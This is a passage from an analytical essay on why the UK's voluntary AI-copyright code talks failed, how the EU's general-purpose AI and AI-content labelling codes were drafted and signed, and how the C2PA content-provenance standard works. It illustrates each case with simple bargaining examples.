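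Six weeks later, the government's chief scientific adviser made a very similar recommendation. In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, Vallance (2023) urged ministers to work with both industries on ways to allow mining "for any purpose", including of copyright works. He thought the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build foundational AI companies, and that restricting training data would probably hold it back. He also recommended a code of practice.

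*HM Government Response to Sir Patrick Vallance's Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) accepted all of Vallance's recommendations and promised that the Intellectual Property Office would produce a code by the summer. The code would help AI companies access copyright works and would protect rightsholders, for example by labelling generated output. A company that committed to the code could expect a rightsholder to offer it "a reasonable licence" in return. The government couldn't guarantee this, because a voluntary code can't force authors or publishers to grant licences.

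### The working group

The IPO chose the working group's members after consulting industry bodies, and it chaired the meetings. *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI and copyright* (Trapova, 2024) lists OpenAI, Stability AI, Microsoft and IBM among the members, along with Getty Images, the BBC, UK Music and the Copyright Licensing Agency. Officials from the culture department, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the competition regulator attended as observers.

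The terms of reference gave the group a very broad task. The group had to identify creators' concerns about AI and the barriers that kept AI companies from using protected material, and propose ways to deal with both. It also had to set out commitments for each side and write down good practice. The code was to cover copyright, performers' rights, database rights and moral rights (such as an author's right to be named).

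Outside the meetings, members could not reveal who had said what. The IPO intended to publish "some materials" about the group, but the terms ruled out publishing summary notes. The IPO told members that it wasn't asking them to endorse the group's output, either personally or for their organisations, because this was a technical working group.

The group first met on 5 June 2023, with the summer deadline already close. In August, an IPO spokesperson told Out-Law that the talks were making progress, and Out-Law expected a code that autumn. The group then asked for more time to prepare a draft, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament. Out-Law (2024) understood that the full group last met on 12 October. On 6 February 2024, the UK government announced that the talks had failed.

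### What the two sides wanted

No draft or offer from the talks is public. A minister refused to publish the minutes when a parliamentarian asked for them, citing the need for candid discussion, commercial confidentiality and the fact that the government was still considering the policy (Parallel Parliament). The best evidence of what the parties wanted is therefore what they said outside the talks.

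In August 2023, the Publishers Association wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking that developers get a licence before using any protected work, be open about their training, and credit and pay the owners. AI developers told a House of Lords committee that they had a right to mine "publicly available and legally accessed works" without a licence. Creative Commons, Wikimedia UK and Research Libraries UK wanted wider access for research and public use, and signed an open letter asking the IPO to clarify whether the code would make public and legally accessed data available for AI training (National Technology News' *Open letter urges government to clarify whether public data will be used*).

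These positions are documented, but parties often demand more in public than they would accept in private. Other accounts of the talks are guesses. Trapova suggests that rightsholders may have pushed for compulsory licensing with opt-outs, while AI companies may have sought low flat rates or argued that training does not reproduce works. She presents these as arguments anyone could imagine. Her guess about rightsholders fits poorly with the Publishers Association's letter, because the publishers wanted developers to ask before using a work, and compulsory licensing with opt-outs would let developers use it unless its owner objected.

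Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, attributed the collapse to the two sides' different views of what would be beneficial, according to Computer Weekly's *Government reaffirms commitment to hold off on AI laws*. She also told the Lords committee that they had found some "commonality" on transparency.

That claim is hard to assess without the minutes. Both sides could support transparency in principle while disagreeing about the detail, as they did in the later consultation. One lawyer quoted in City AM's *AI code of conduct 'always doomed to fail' say UK lawyers* thought tracing training data and explaining outputs would cost enough to make some smaller companies unviable. Such costs, together with developers' fear of lawsuits, are a plausible reason why the parties couldn't agree on a code despite their common ground, but there is no public evidence that the talks failed over disclosure.

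### A threat without a direction

The government twice warned that legislation might follow if the parties failed to agree, but it didn't say what the law would require. Parliament could have helped developers by reviving the exception or helped rightsholders by requiring licences.

Each side had reason to expect the law it wanted. Developers could point to Vallance's advice, which the government had accepted. Rightsholders had just defeated the exception, and in August 2023 the Commons culture committee urged ministers not to bring it back.

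Talks could fail even if both sides were certain that Parliament would legislate without a deal, because each side might expect the law to favour it. Suppose a licensing law would make developers pay rightsholders 20, a copyright exception would let them pay nothing, and lobbying over the bill would cost each side 2. If both sides thought the two laws equally likely, rightsholders would accept as little as 10 − 2 = 8 and developers would pay up to 10 + 2 = 12, so they could reach a deal. But if rightsholders put the chance of a licensing law at 70 per cent, they would want at least 14 − 2 = 12. If developers put it at 30 per cent, they would pay no more than 6 + 2 = 8, and no payment would satisfy both sides.

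Nobody has published the real negotiators' forecasts, so this shows only that an ambiguous threat could have been enough to prevent a deal. More direct evidence suggests that the threat was weak. In August 2023 the IPO told Out-Law that it was not pursuing legislative reform and was concentrating on the voluntary code. Its terms of reference described the dispute as one that industry "can, and should, seek to fix itself". The summer deadline passed and the government did nothing to increase the pressure.

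Donelan was still reluctant to legislate when the talks collapsed. She told the Lords committee that "lurching towards legislation" on AI could "bind our hands", though she didn't rule out a law. The committee had just called on ministers to prepare one if the parties could not settle the dispute by the spring. That call can't have caused the talks to stall, because the committee's report came out on 2 February 2024, nearly four months after the group's last full meeting.

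Ministers could have strengthened the threat by publishing a bill, but that would have forced them to choose a side, which they had avoided doing since withdrawing the exception.

### Existing law and the option to wait

The parties also disagreed about existing law. The creative industries insisted that any company training a model on their work needed permission. Many AI companies replied that data mining exceptions, or fair use in the United States, already allowed them to train without it, as Complete Music Update's *Planned UK code of practice on copyright and AI shelved* (2024) explains.

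The government partly supported the rightsholders. While it was still committed to the code, it told the culture committee that AI reproduction of protected works "will infringe copyright" unless a licence or an exception permits it (Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government commits to developing AI or copyright code of practice*). This ought to have brought the two sides' forecasts closer together. But ministers can't decide how a court will interpret the law, and a developer could accept the statement while arguing that it didn't apply to a model trained in California.

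Getty Images was already suing Stability AI, and both were members of the working group. Getty's copyright claim later failed in the High Court. By Harter's test, the dispute wasn't yet ready for negotiation. A concession in the working group could also have been awkward for either company if it implied a view of the law that its barristers were arguing against.

Both sides could manage without a code. The law already favoured rightsholders, at least on commercial copying in the UK, and a code might have obliged them to license work they would rather withhold. Developers could keep training their models without an agreement. In May 2024 the Commons science and technology committee warned that the status quo potentially gave developers unlimited free use of copyright material (Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report urges copyright licensing framework for AI* (2024)).

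Large media companies could also license their archives privately. In the summer of 2023, Slaughter and May cited a Financial Times report that some were already seeking direct agreements with AI companies. Creators too small to negotiate their own licences had the most to gain from a code. Trade bodies represented many of them in the group, but had little to withhold from a developer that could train abroad.

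These outside options explain the failure better than the disagreement over what Parliament would do, because they gave both sides a reason to refuse an unattractive code even if neither expected legislation. A modest agreement on disclosure or labelling might still have left both sides better off, but the public record can't show whether anyone proposed one.

### Whether the process was to blame

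Trapova thought that bringing opponents together was sensible and that a code was achievable. But she criticised the IPO for choosing the members without a public call for participants and then telling the public almost nothing. The IPO invited Stability AI and Getty, although neither had replied to the government's 2021 consultation. She could not tell whether any member represented open licensing, such as the Creative Commons licences that let people reuse a work on stated conditions. UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, was there to represent academics, but it was unclear how it had gathered their views.

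She contrasted the IPO with the US Copyright Office, which held four listening sessions on AI in 2023. The sessions covered different creative fields, and nearly 4,000 people watched them live.

These objections don't explain the collapse very well, though they are good criticisms of how the government made policy. Adding researchers and open-licensing groups would have made the talks more representative, but it would also have given the group more interests to reconcile. The American sessions collected opinions and didn't require participants to agree on a text. A publisher's representative might also be more willing to suggest a compromise in private than on a livestream.

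Even so, the Intellectual Property Office could have been more open without revealing who said what. Its *Transparency working group agendas*, published for a separate group on music, show that members were discussing successive drafts of a code and the main outstanding issues. Similar notes from the AI talks would have shown later negotiators where the parties had nearly agreed.

One of the design's two more serious problems was that few people knew what the code was for. In August 2023, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, which publishes Out-Law, called the terms of reference vague. After the collapse, Paul Joseph of the law firm Linklaters told City AM that "it was difficult to understand what the code was intended to achieve". The group had to discuss access, payment, labelling and several kinds of legal right, with no indication of which ones a successful code had to settle, although a broad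 agenda can give negotiators more to trade.

The other problem was that responsibility for writing the code shifted from the IPO to the group. In March 2023 the government said the IPO would produce the code, using the group to learn about barriers to data mining. Later that year the group itself was preparing a draft, and its failure to agree ended the project in February 2024.

Under the terms of reference, members weren't expected to endorse the output, so the IPO could have written a text after hearing from them and invited companies to sign it. That would have stopped any one member from blocking publication, but reluctant companies could still have refused to sign, and the code would probably have had few signatories. The IPO would also have needed rightsholders' cooperation to deliver the promised licences.

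The government was also optimistic in hoping to have a code within months. The parties had spent the previous year fighting over the exception, so they needed time to build trust, as Ansell and Gash recommend. More time might have helped, but the group did not meet in full between October and February, when it still had time.

### When the government did choose a side

Labour won the general election of July 2024. That December, the new government consulted on four options for copyright law and favoured a data mining exception with an opt-out and transparency measures. The other options were leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, and introducing a broad data mining exception.

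The consultation drew 11,520 responses. According to Out-Law, 88 per cent of respondents wanted to require licences in all cases and only 3 per cent chose the government's option. The UK government acknowledged that many responses repeated or built on template letters, so the percentages partly reflect how well the creative industries organised their campaign. Criticism from some AI companies and researchers is more revealing. They thought the option would be stricter than the rules in other countries and so would fail to make the UK competitive.

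The government's compromise appealed to neither side. Creative businesses thought that opting out would be impractical and that an exception would reduce the value of their work. Developers compared the proposal with the laws of countries where they could already train models. This fits the outside-option explanation well, since each side compared the compromise with something it thought it could keep or get elsewhere.

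The consultation is also a partial test of whether the code collapsed because the threat of legislation was ambiguous. Once ministers had said which approach they favoured, rightsholders could have tried to negotiate the best available opt-out before Parliament imposed one. Instead they campaigned against it, since they had defeated an exception in 2023 and had good reason to think they could do so again.

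According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the technology secretary Liz Kendall and the culture secretary Lisa Nandy told the Lords committee in January 2026 that the government had been wrong to state a preference. They called it a moment to "reset". Two months later, the government's report on copyright and AI confirmed that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option.

Rightsholders were much less successful at winning new laws than at blocking them. The Commons rejected the Lords' disclosure duty in 2025, and the March 2026 report put off any change to copyright law. For most of this period, each side could stop the law it feared but couldn't secure the one it wanted. Under those conditions, either side's threat of legislation is weak, so the other doesn't have to offer much to avoid it.

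A stated plan to require licences would have tested the threat theory better, because it would have put the pressure on developers. Neither government made this its preferred option, so the British case can't show whether developers would have signed a code to avoid such a law.

The UK case also gives critics of negotiated codes only mixed support. The talks gave the government a reason to wait. The Lords committee later complained of a "failed series of roundtables" and argued that the government's reluctance to act amounted to endorsing technology companies' practices (Computing's *House of Lords Committee slams government inaction on LLM copyright misuse*). But the end of the talks did not lead to a law that helped rightsholders. Some delay was also in their interest, because the most recent legislative proposal in 2023 was a copyright exception they opposed.

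### New groups and an unanswered letter

The government has continued to bring the two sides together. In July 2025 the technology and culture secretaries convened the first meeting of new expert working groups. Vallance, by then a minister, explained the groups' origins in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The technology department said the groups would feed into wider discussions with both sectors (DSIT, 2025). The government drew on technical working groups for its March 2026 report, so the talks could help it even if the members never agreed on a text.

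With the report, ministers announced a consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance), a taskforce on labelling, and a review of how creators can control their work online. They also planned a working group for independent and smaller creative organisations, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. The group could give small creators a more direct voice than they had in 2023, but it won't give them more bargaining power. The government is also setting up the Creative Content Exchange, an online marketplace for licensing digitised cultural works, which could help owners and developers make deals without a sector-wide code.

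Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade replied to Phelan's petition on the government's behalf and still listed the smaller creators' group as work under way. The culture department kept an interest in the subject. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister and department were now in charge of AI and copyright. She also asked when the digital replicas consultation, planned for the summer, would begin, and whether the labelling taskforce would still publish an interim report that autumn. She requested answers by 30 October, but Murray does not appear to have published a reply by early December.

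## Did the EU code for general-purpose AI succeed, and for whom?

The British talks had no law behind them and ended when the two industries couldn't agree on a text. The EU had passed its AI Act before work on its code began, and didn't require the two sides to agree. It finished the code just over nine months after the opening meeting.

### What the Act requires and what signing changes

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model is this advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations.

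These duties are broad, and the code turns them into specific measures in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate, so a provider can use it as evidence of compliance, though not as conclusive evidence. The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that a provider must still check that its copyright policy satisfies national law and may be liable if it doesn't.

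A company that signs the code gets a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and says they will benefit from increased trust. It also promised that, during the first year, it would assume signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every measure. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

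A company that doesn't sign has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, which may mean comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

The AI Act originally let the Commission write common rules or give a code "general validity" across the EU if companies didn't cooperate. The Act didn't define the term, but it probably meant that every provider would have to use the code to show compliance, whether or not it had signed.

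The Commission never gave the code general validity and can no longer do so. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, removed this power from Article 56 (Council of the EU, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission can still write common rules, but only if it decides that the code is inadequate after all.

A company's outside option is therefore to comply with the Act without the code. Suppose that proving compliance costs a developer €1 million a year if it signs and €4 million if it doesn't. Signing saves it €3 million, so it will accept a code whose additional demands cost less than that. It would refuse a code that required dataset checks costing €5 million. But if the AI Office questioned non-signatories so closely that their costs rose to €8 million, the developer would save €7 million by signing and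 would accept the checks. So how strict a voluntary code can be depends partly on how the regulator treats companies that don't sign.

### Who had to agree

The AI Office appointed the code's 13 independent authors as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. Most worked in computer science or AI governance, and two law professors drafted the copyright chapter. The 13 could include a rule even if most participants opposed it.

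The code would have had no legal value if the Commission and the AI Board had found it inadequate, and little practical value if developers had refused to sign. The chairs therefore had to satisfy both regulators and developers. They wanted the support of rightsholders and campaigners, but could finish the code without it.

This made a code much easier to produce than in Britain. Any text was possible if the regulators and enough developers preferred it to having no code, however much authors disliked it. Reporters Without Borders walked out over the code's treatment of disinformation and deepfakes but couldn't stop the process.

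The code also shifted some decisions from legislators to the chairs. Neither the Commission's original proposal for the Act nor the first positions of the Parliament and the member states included codes for these models. The idea apparently came from France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 opposed binding rules for the models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that negotiators then weakened most of the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. If so, campaigners were in a weaker position when they tried to use the code to regain what they had lost in the law.

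### Who met the chairs separately

Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening plenary on 30 September 2024. The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Eighteen of the meetings were open to every category of stakeholder, according to the AI Office's closing message, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC republished as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

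In addition to the plenaries, developers could attend workshops of their own with the chairs in each drafting round, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops.

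In the working group meetings, those organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, although they could react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for the full list of participants but never received it, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

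Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. Officials told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group Article 19.

Google complained from the other side, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were a small minority of the participants, but that mattered little because the chairs didn't decide by vote. A company that can discuss a draft with its authors probably has more influence than an organisation competing with hundreds of others to ask one question.

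Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels. The Commission's own description of the workshops contradicts his claim about the channels. The Commission has a better defence in Article 56, which gives developers a larger role than other participants. Developers are also the only companies the code would bind, and they know most about how their models work. The chairs could meet other groups on request, and the AI Office published every draft.

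Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society. But the technical meetings could have been separate without being so secret. The Commission promised transparency about the workshops, yet Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that other participants never received the minutes. Without the minutes, a publisher couldn't respond to what a developer had told the chairs.

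The report also criticises the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant in French companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the researchers that such ties weren't necessarily a conflict of interest but could be problematic. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, but nobody has shown that they changed the code.

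### Two changes to the text

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Two changes show how far the drafts moved towards what developers wanted.

The first two drafts would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they got from others. These checks would have covered material scraped by third parties, which a developer's promises about its own crawlers do not cover. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft argued in confidential papers that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Under the third draft, developers would only have had to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the datasets.

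The final text didn't restore the stronger duty. Its copyright chapter has no safeguards against misuse of data from third parties, according to an analysis by lawyers at William Fry reported in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*.

The other change concerned large-scale illegal discrimination, as when a model helps many employers reject applicants because of their ethnicity. The second draft listed this among the systemic risks that providers of advanced models had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical wording, asked the drafters to make assessing it optional, and the third draft did so. Providers then had to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers would decide what was foreseeable.

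The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated their lobbying, but it doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have moved discrimination to the optional list because they doubted it fitted the Act's definition of a systemic risk. The Act says such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a small, simple model can also discriminate against job applicants. Campaigners could reply that a very capable model can spread the same bias much more widely, because far more employers may use it.

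The evidence of influence is stronger for the copyright checks. Developers objected mainly to the burden of proving compliance, and the drafters weakened the duty before apparently dropping it. Developers also pushed hardest on copyright. A business lobby document called it the "make or break" chapter, and a non-profit representative who followed the talks said resistance to outside evaluation of models was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright.

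Corporate Europe Observatory published its comparison before the final text came out, so it can't show what the last round of drafting changed elsewhere. Not every cut weakened the code. In a letter reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that they had removed performance indicators but sharpened the reporting commitments. They also acknowledged that the draft wasn't yet as clear as the final version should be.

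A legal critique published by Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft still went beyond the duties in the Act and that the Commission would exceed its powers by approving it unchanged. The chairs thus had a legal as well as a commercial reason to make some cuts. Leading members of the European Parliament later described the final code as a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

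### When signatures become the goal

Shortly before the final text appeared, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) offered an explanation for developers' strong influence. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, a think tank. They argued that some people in the EU had begun to judge the code by whether large American companies signed it, which let a company demand a weaker text by threatening not to sign. They also accused the Commission of giving a few of these companies exclusive access to the latest version.

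An anonymous campaigner quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory also said the drafters had to offer the large developers enough to get them to sign, because the whole exercise would look like a waste of resources if they refused.

The number of signatures is a poor target. The developer in the earlier example saves €3 million by signing, but a company with a large legal department might save only €1 million, because it can prove compliance cheaply by other means. If the Commission wants both to sign, the code's additional demands can't cost the second company more than €1 million. The company that needs the code least therefore limits how strict it can be for everyone. The Commission would get a stricter code by accepting that this company will stay out.

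Meta's conduct suggests that concessions don't always persuade a developer to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati say Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it wouldn't sign the code. They take this as evidence that its decision had little to do with the contents, and suggest that American companies were refusing partly to show support for the US government. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, however, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. If so, Meta was bargaining, but the later changes didn't persuade it.

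The US mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and President Trump had threatened tariffs in response to European taxes or fines on American technology companies. Like the platforms that appealed to Washington over Australia's news charge, developers could hope that US pressure would weaken the law behind the code. This made their outside option look better than it would have under the Act alone.

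Nemitz and Oueslati advised the Commission to stop seeking signatures. It could instead give the code general validity, perhaps in a stricter version, so that companies would have to follow it to sell in Europe. They would then have gained much less by refusing to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that the Commission would have to write its own rules if large companies didn't sign, but Article 56(9), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, doesn't require this. The Commission "may" write rules only if the code is unfinished or inadequate, so a boycott of an adequate code wouldn't have been enough. General validity was the stronger threat, and the EU gave it up a year later.

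### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral, and lists xAI separately because it signed only part. The total is lower than the 26 or so in August 2025, but the Commission says some signatures may take time to appear, so support hasn't necessarily fallen.

The companies that haven't signed the code matter more than the number that have. Meta, Apple and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not signatories. Meta and the Chinese companies have released some of the most widely used models that anyone can download and adapt, so the code covers this part of the market poorly.

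Meta's Joel Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet, in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also thought it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. The Commission maintains that the code creates no obligations beyond the Act. Both claims can be partly true, since a company can meet a general duty to reduce risks in many ways, and signing the code limits its choice among them.

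xAI's partial signature is harder to reconcile with the Act. Article 56 lets providers of less advanced models sign up to only the duties in Article 53, which cover transparency and copyright. xAI did the reverse. The Commission accepted this, so in practice there are three codes, and a developer can accept safety commitments while avoiding the copyright ones. This probably brings in more signatures, but it weakens the position of authors, because a developer can get most of the credit for joining without offering them anything.

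Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) nevertheless judged the code valuable because it clarified what the Act required and gave other governments an example of how to involve many people in writing rules for AI. Google's Kent Walker had warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe, yet Google signed. For Chatham House, this showed that technology companies complain about European rules but mostly try to comply with them.

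That is a fair point about the Act but less convincing as praise for the code, because signatories and non-signatories must obey the same law. The code gave developers an easier way to show that they complied, on terms they had helped to shape.

### Why rightsholders rejected the code

The coalition that rejected the code on 30 July 2025 represented authors, actors, musicians, journalists and translators as well as large publishers and record companies. These groups united against the code even though they often disagree about how to divide money. In IFPI's joint statement, they argued that legislators had written the copyright provisions of Article 53 to help rightsholders enforce their rights, but that the Commission had produced measures that benefited the developers they accused of infringement.

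The statement also rejected the Commission's guidelines and its template for the training-content summary. Before the code was finished, Nina George of the European Writers' Council had called for a list of works by title, which the template doesn't require.

A voluntary guide to the Act could hardly create a right to payment or decide whether training on copyright works was legal. But the chairs could have kept the checks on third-party datasets, a concession that the first two drafts had offered rightsholders.

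Rightsholders had no veto over the code, so they had little to lose by rejecting it. They kept their right to sue, and they could tell legislators that the voluntary approach had failed. In their statement, they asked the Parliament and the member states to challenge the outcome, and the Parliament took up much of their case in a resolution in March 2026. It noted that not every provider had signed the code, "in particular its copyright chapter". It favoured an itemised list of the protected works used in training, and a presumption that a developer who was not fully transparent had used a work.

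The Parliament agreed with rightsholders that the code was weak and treated that as a reason to demand more, which is some evidence against the fear that a weak code will persuade legislators to drop the matter. But its resolution did not change the law, and rightsholders gained no new rights when the Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the Omnibus four months later. The Omnibus changed the articles on both sides of Article 53 but left the copyright duties in it as they were.

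It is unclear whether they would have done better without a code. Developers would still have had to adopt a copyright policy, and the Commission might have written common rules. Those rules could have been stricter, but the same companies and the same American government would have lobbied over them.

### Whether signatories have had better treatment

The Commission's promise to be patient with signatories meant little in the first year, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone until 2 August 2026. Meta, which refused to sign, had about as little to fear that year as Google, which signed.

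Signatories clearly benefited from regular contact with the regulator. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. A company that takes part can influence what a vague commitment means in practice. Rightsholders and campaigners, who struggled to meet the chairs during the drafting, are not signatories and have no comparable forum.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent on 24 August 2026, gave it its first chance to treat signatories and non-signatories differently under its new powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found that the office had been very cooperative until then. It now expected providers to have prepared their documents and either signed the code or found another way to meet its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55, whether or not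 they had signed.

There is little public evidence so far that non-signatories received more requests or harder ones. Three months is a short time, and regulators usually keep such correspondence confidential. It would be useful to compare Meta with a signatory that has similar models, counting the requests and demands for access each company received and the time it spent answering them. If the difference is small, signing has saved companies less than the Commission promised.

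The consequences Meta faces for not signing will affect the next version of the code. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, and companies will have to decide whether to sign any update. Developers will be able to demand more concessions if Meta faces few consequences, but the chairs will be able to ask more of developers if Meta has to answer many more questions than its competitors.

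Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, predicted that the code would succeed only if the EU had the political will and the staff to enforce it. The Omnibus gave the AI Office a right to "adequate resources" but left the amount to the normal budget process. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may help authors, because a developer's employees can see records that a rightsholder can't.

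### The code on AI-generated content

The EU used a similar method for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which it published in June 2026. The underlying duties took effect on 2 August. They cover deepfakes, other synthetic media and some machine-written text, and breaches can bring fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's global turnover, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026).

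About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 by 18 November. That total is more than ten times the number that signed the code for general-purpose AI, but far more organisations were eligible. The section for companies that provide AI systems or marking tools has 103 signatories. The section for organisations that use AI to make content has 219, including Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and many small marketing agencies. Fifty-six signed both.

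The choices of the largest companies are more informative.

| | Code for general-purpose AI | Code on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not listed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not listed |
| Apple | Not listed | Not listed |

Adobe and TikTok are also missing from the second list, although both handle large amounts of synthetic media. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, companies that don't sign face much the same consequences as under the first code. Companies can sign either section of this code but can't pick individual commitments within a section.

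Meta signed the second code, so it probably didn't refuse the first simply because it opposed European codes or wanted to please Washington. The terms or the timing probably mattered. The second code doesn't cover training data or systemic risk, and it may have required little that Meta wasn't already planning. Penalties were also closer for the second code. When Meta refused the first code in July 2025, the Commission couldn't fine it for another year, whereas the labelling duties took effect within two months of the second code's publication.

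Amazon did the reverse, so a company's general attitude to regulation doesn't reliably predict whether it will sign. Each company seems to have compared the particular code with its own way of complying, as the outside-option theory predicts. But neither Meta nor Amazon had to reveal its costs, and other explanations remain possible.

The number of signatures also can't show whether the second code works. People depicted in deepfakes can't sign it, so the list of signatories doesn't show whether they accept it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, so researchers have had only a few days to compare signatories with other companies under the full rules.

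## Are technical standards easier to agree?

Companies that promise to label AI-generated media, such as the signatories of the EU's second code, need a format that other companies' software can read. A standards body can settle the format without deciding who must use it or who pays. This makes agreement easier but leaves much of the original dispute unresolved.

### How a media file carries a signed record

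C2PA's standard, which the public knows as Content Credentials, attaches a record of origin to a photograph, video, sound recording or document. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes statements, called assertions, about when and how it took the picture. One assertion contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The camera combines the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which is normally stored inside the file.

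If the photographer crops the picture, the editing program adds its own manifest, which records the crop and refers to the first one. A viewer's software can recalculate the hash and check the signatures. It also checks that each product's certificate comes from an approved authority, much as a web browser does when it connects to a website. If everything matches, the viewer knows which products handled the picture and that nobody has altered it since the last signature. The picture may still mislead, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event.

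Compressing the picture for a website changes the file, so the hash no longer matches. C2PA therefore also supports watermarks and fingerprints based on what the picture looks like. imgkey's technical explainer *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* describes these as less precise than a hash but able to survive moderate changes to the file. Software can use them to find the manifest in a database after a website has removed it from the picture.

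C2PA's members had to agree on how to calculate the hash, how to describe an edit, where to put the manifest in each type of file and whose certificates to trust. On most of these points it matters more that everyone makes the same choice than which choice they make.

### Why competitors could agree on a format

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. Adobe was already leading the Content Authenticity Initiative, and Microsoft and the BBC were working on authenticating news through Project Origin. If each project had produced its own format, a news site's software might have been unable to read the record on a picture edited with Adobe software.

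Suppose two firms, A and B, must each choose between two formats. A prefers the first, perhaps because its products already use something similar, and B prefers the second. In each cell of the table, A's gain comes first.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both firms would rather share either format than use different ones. If they have to choose without talking, neither can be sure what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks its own favourite 10 times out of 17. They then match only 48 per cent of the time, and each can expect a gain of about 4.1, well below the 7 it would get if both used the other's favourite. Talking is therefore valuable, and the agreement needs no penalty to hold. Once B expects A to use format 1, B gets 7 by doing the same and nothing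 by using the other format.

A "do not train" signal for websites has different payoffs. Suppose that obeying it costs AI developers 5 and benefits publishers by 5. Developers would rather have no signal, and publishers can't compensate them without giving up everything they gain. If the signal were worth 7 to publishers, they could pay developers 6 and each side would gain 1. But standards committees seldom arrange such payments. Simcoe (2010) explains in *Standard Setting Committees* that they often limit them, partly for fear of competition law.

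### Who runs C2PA

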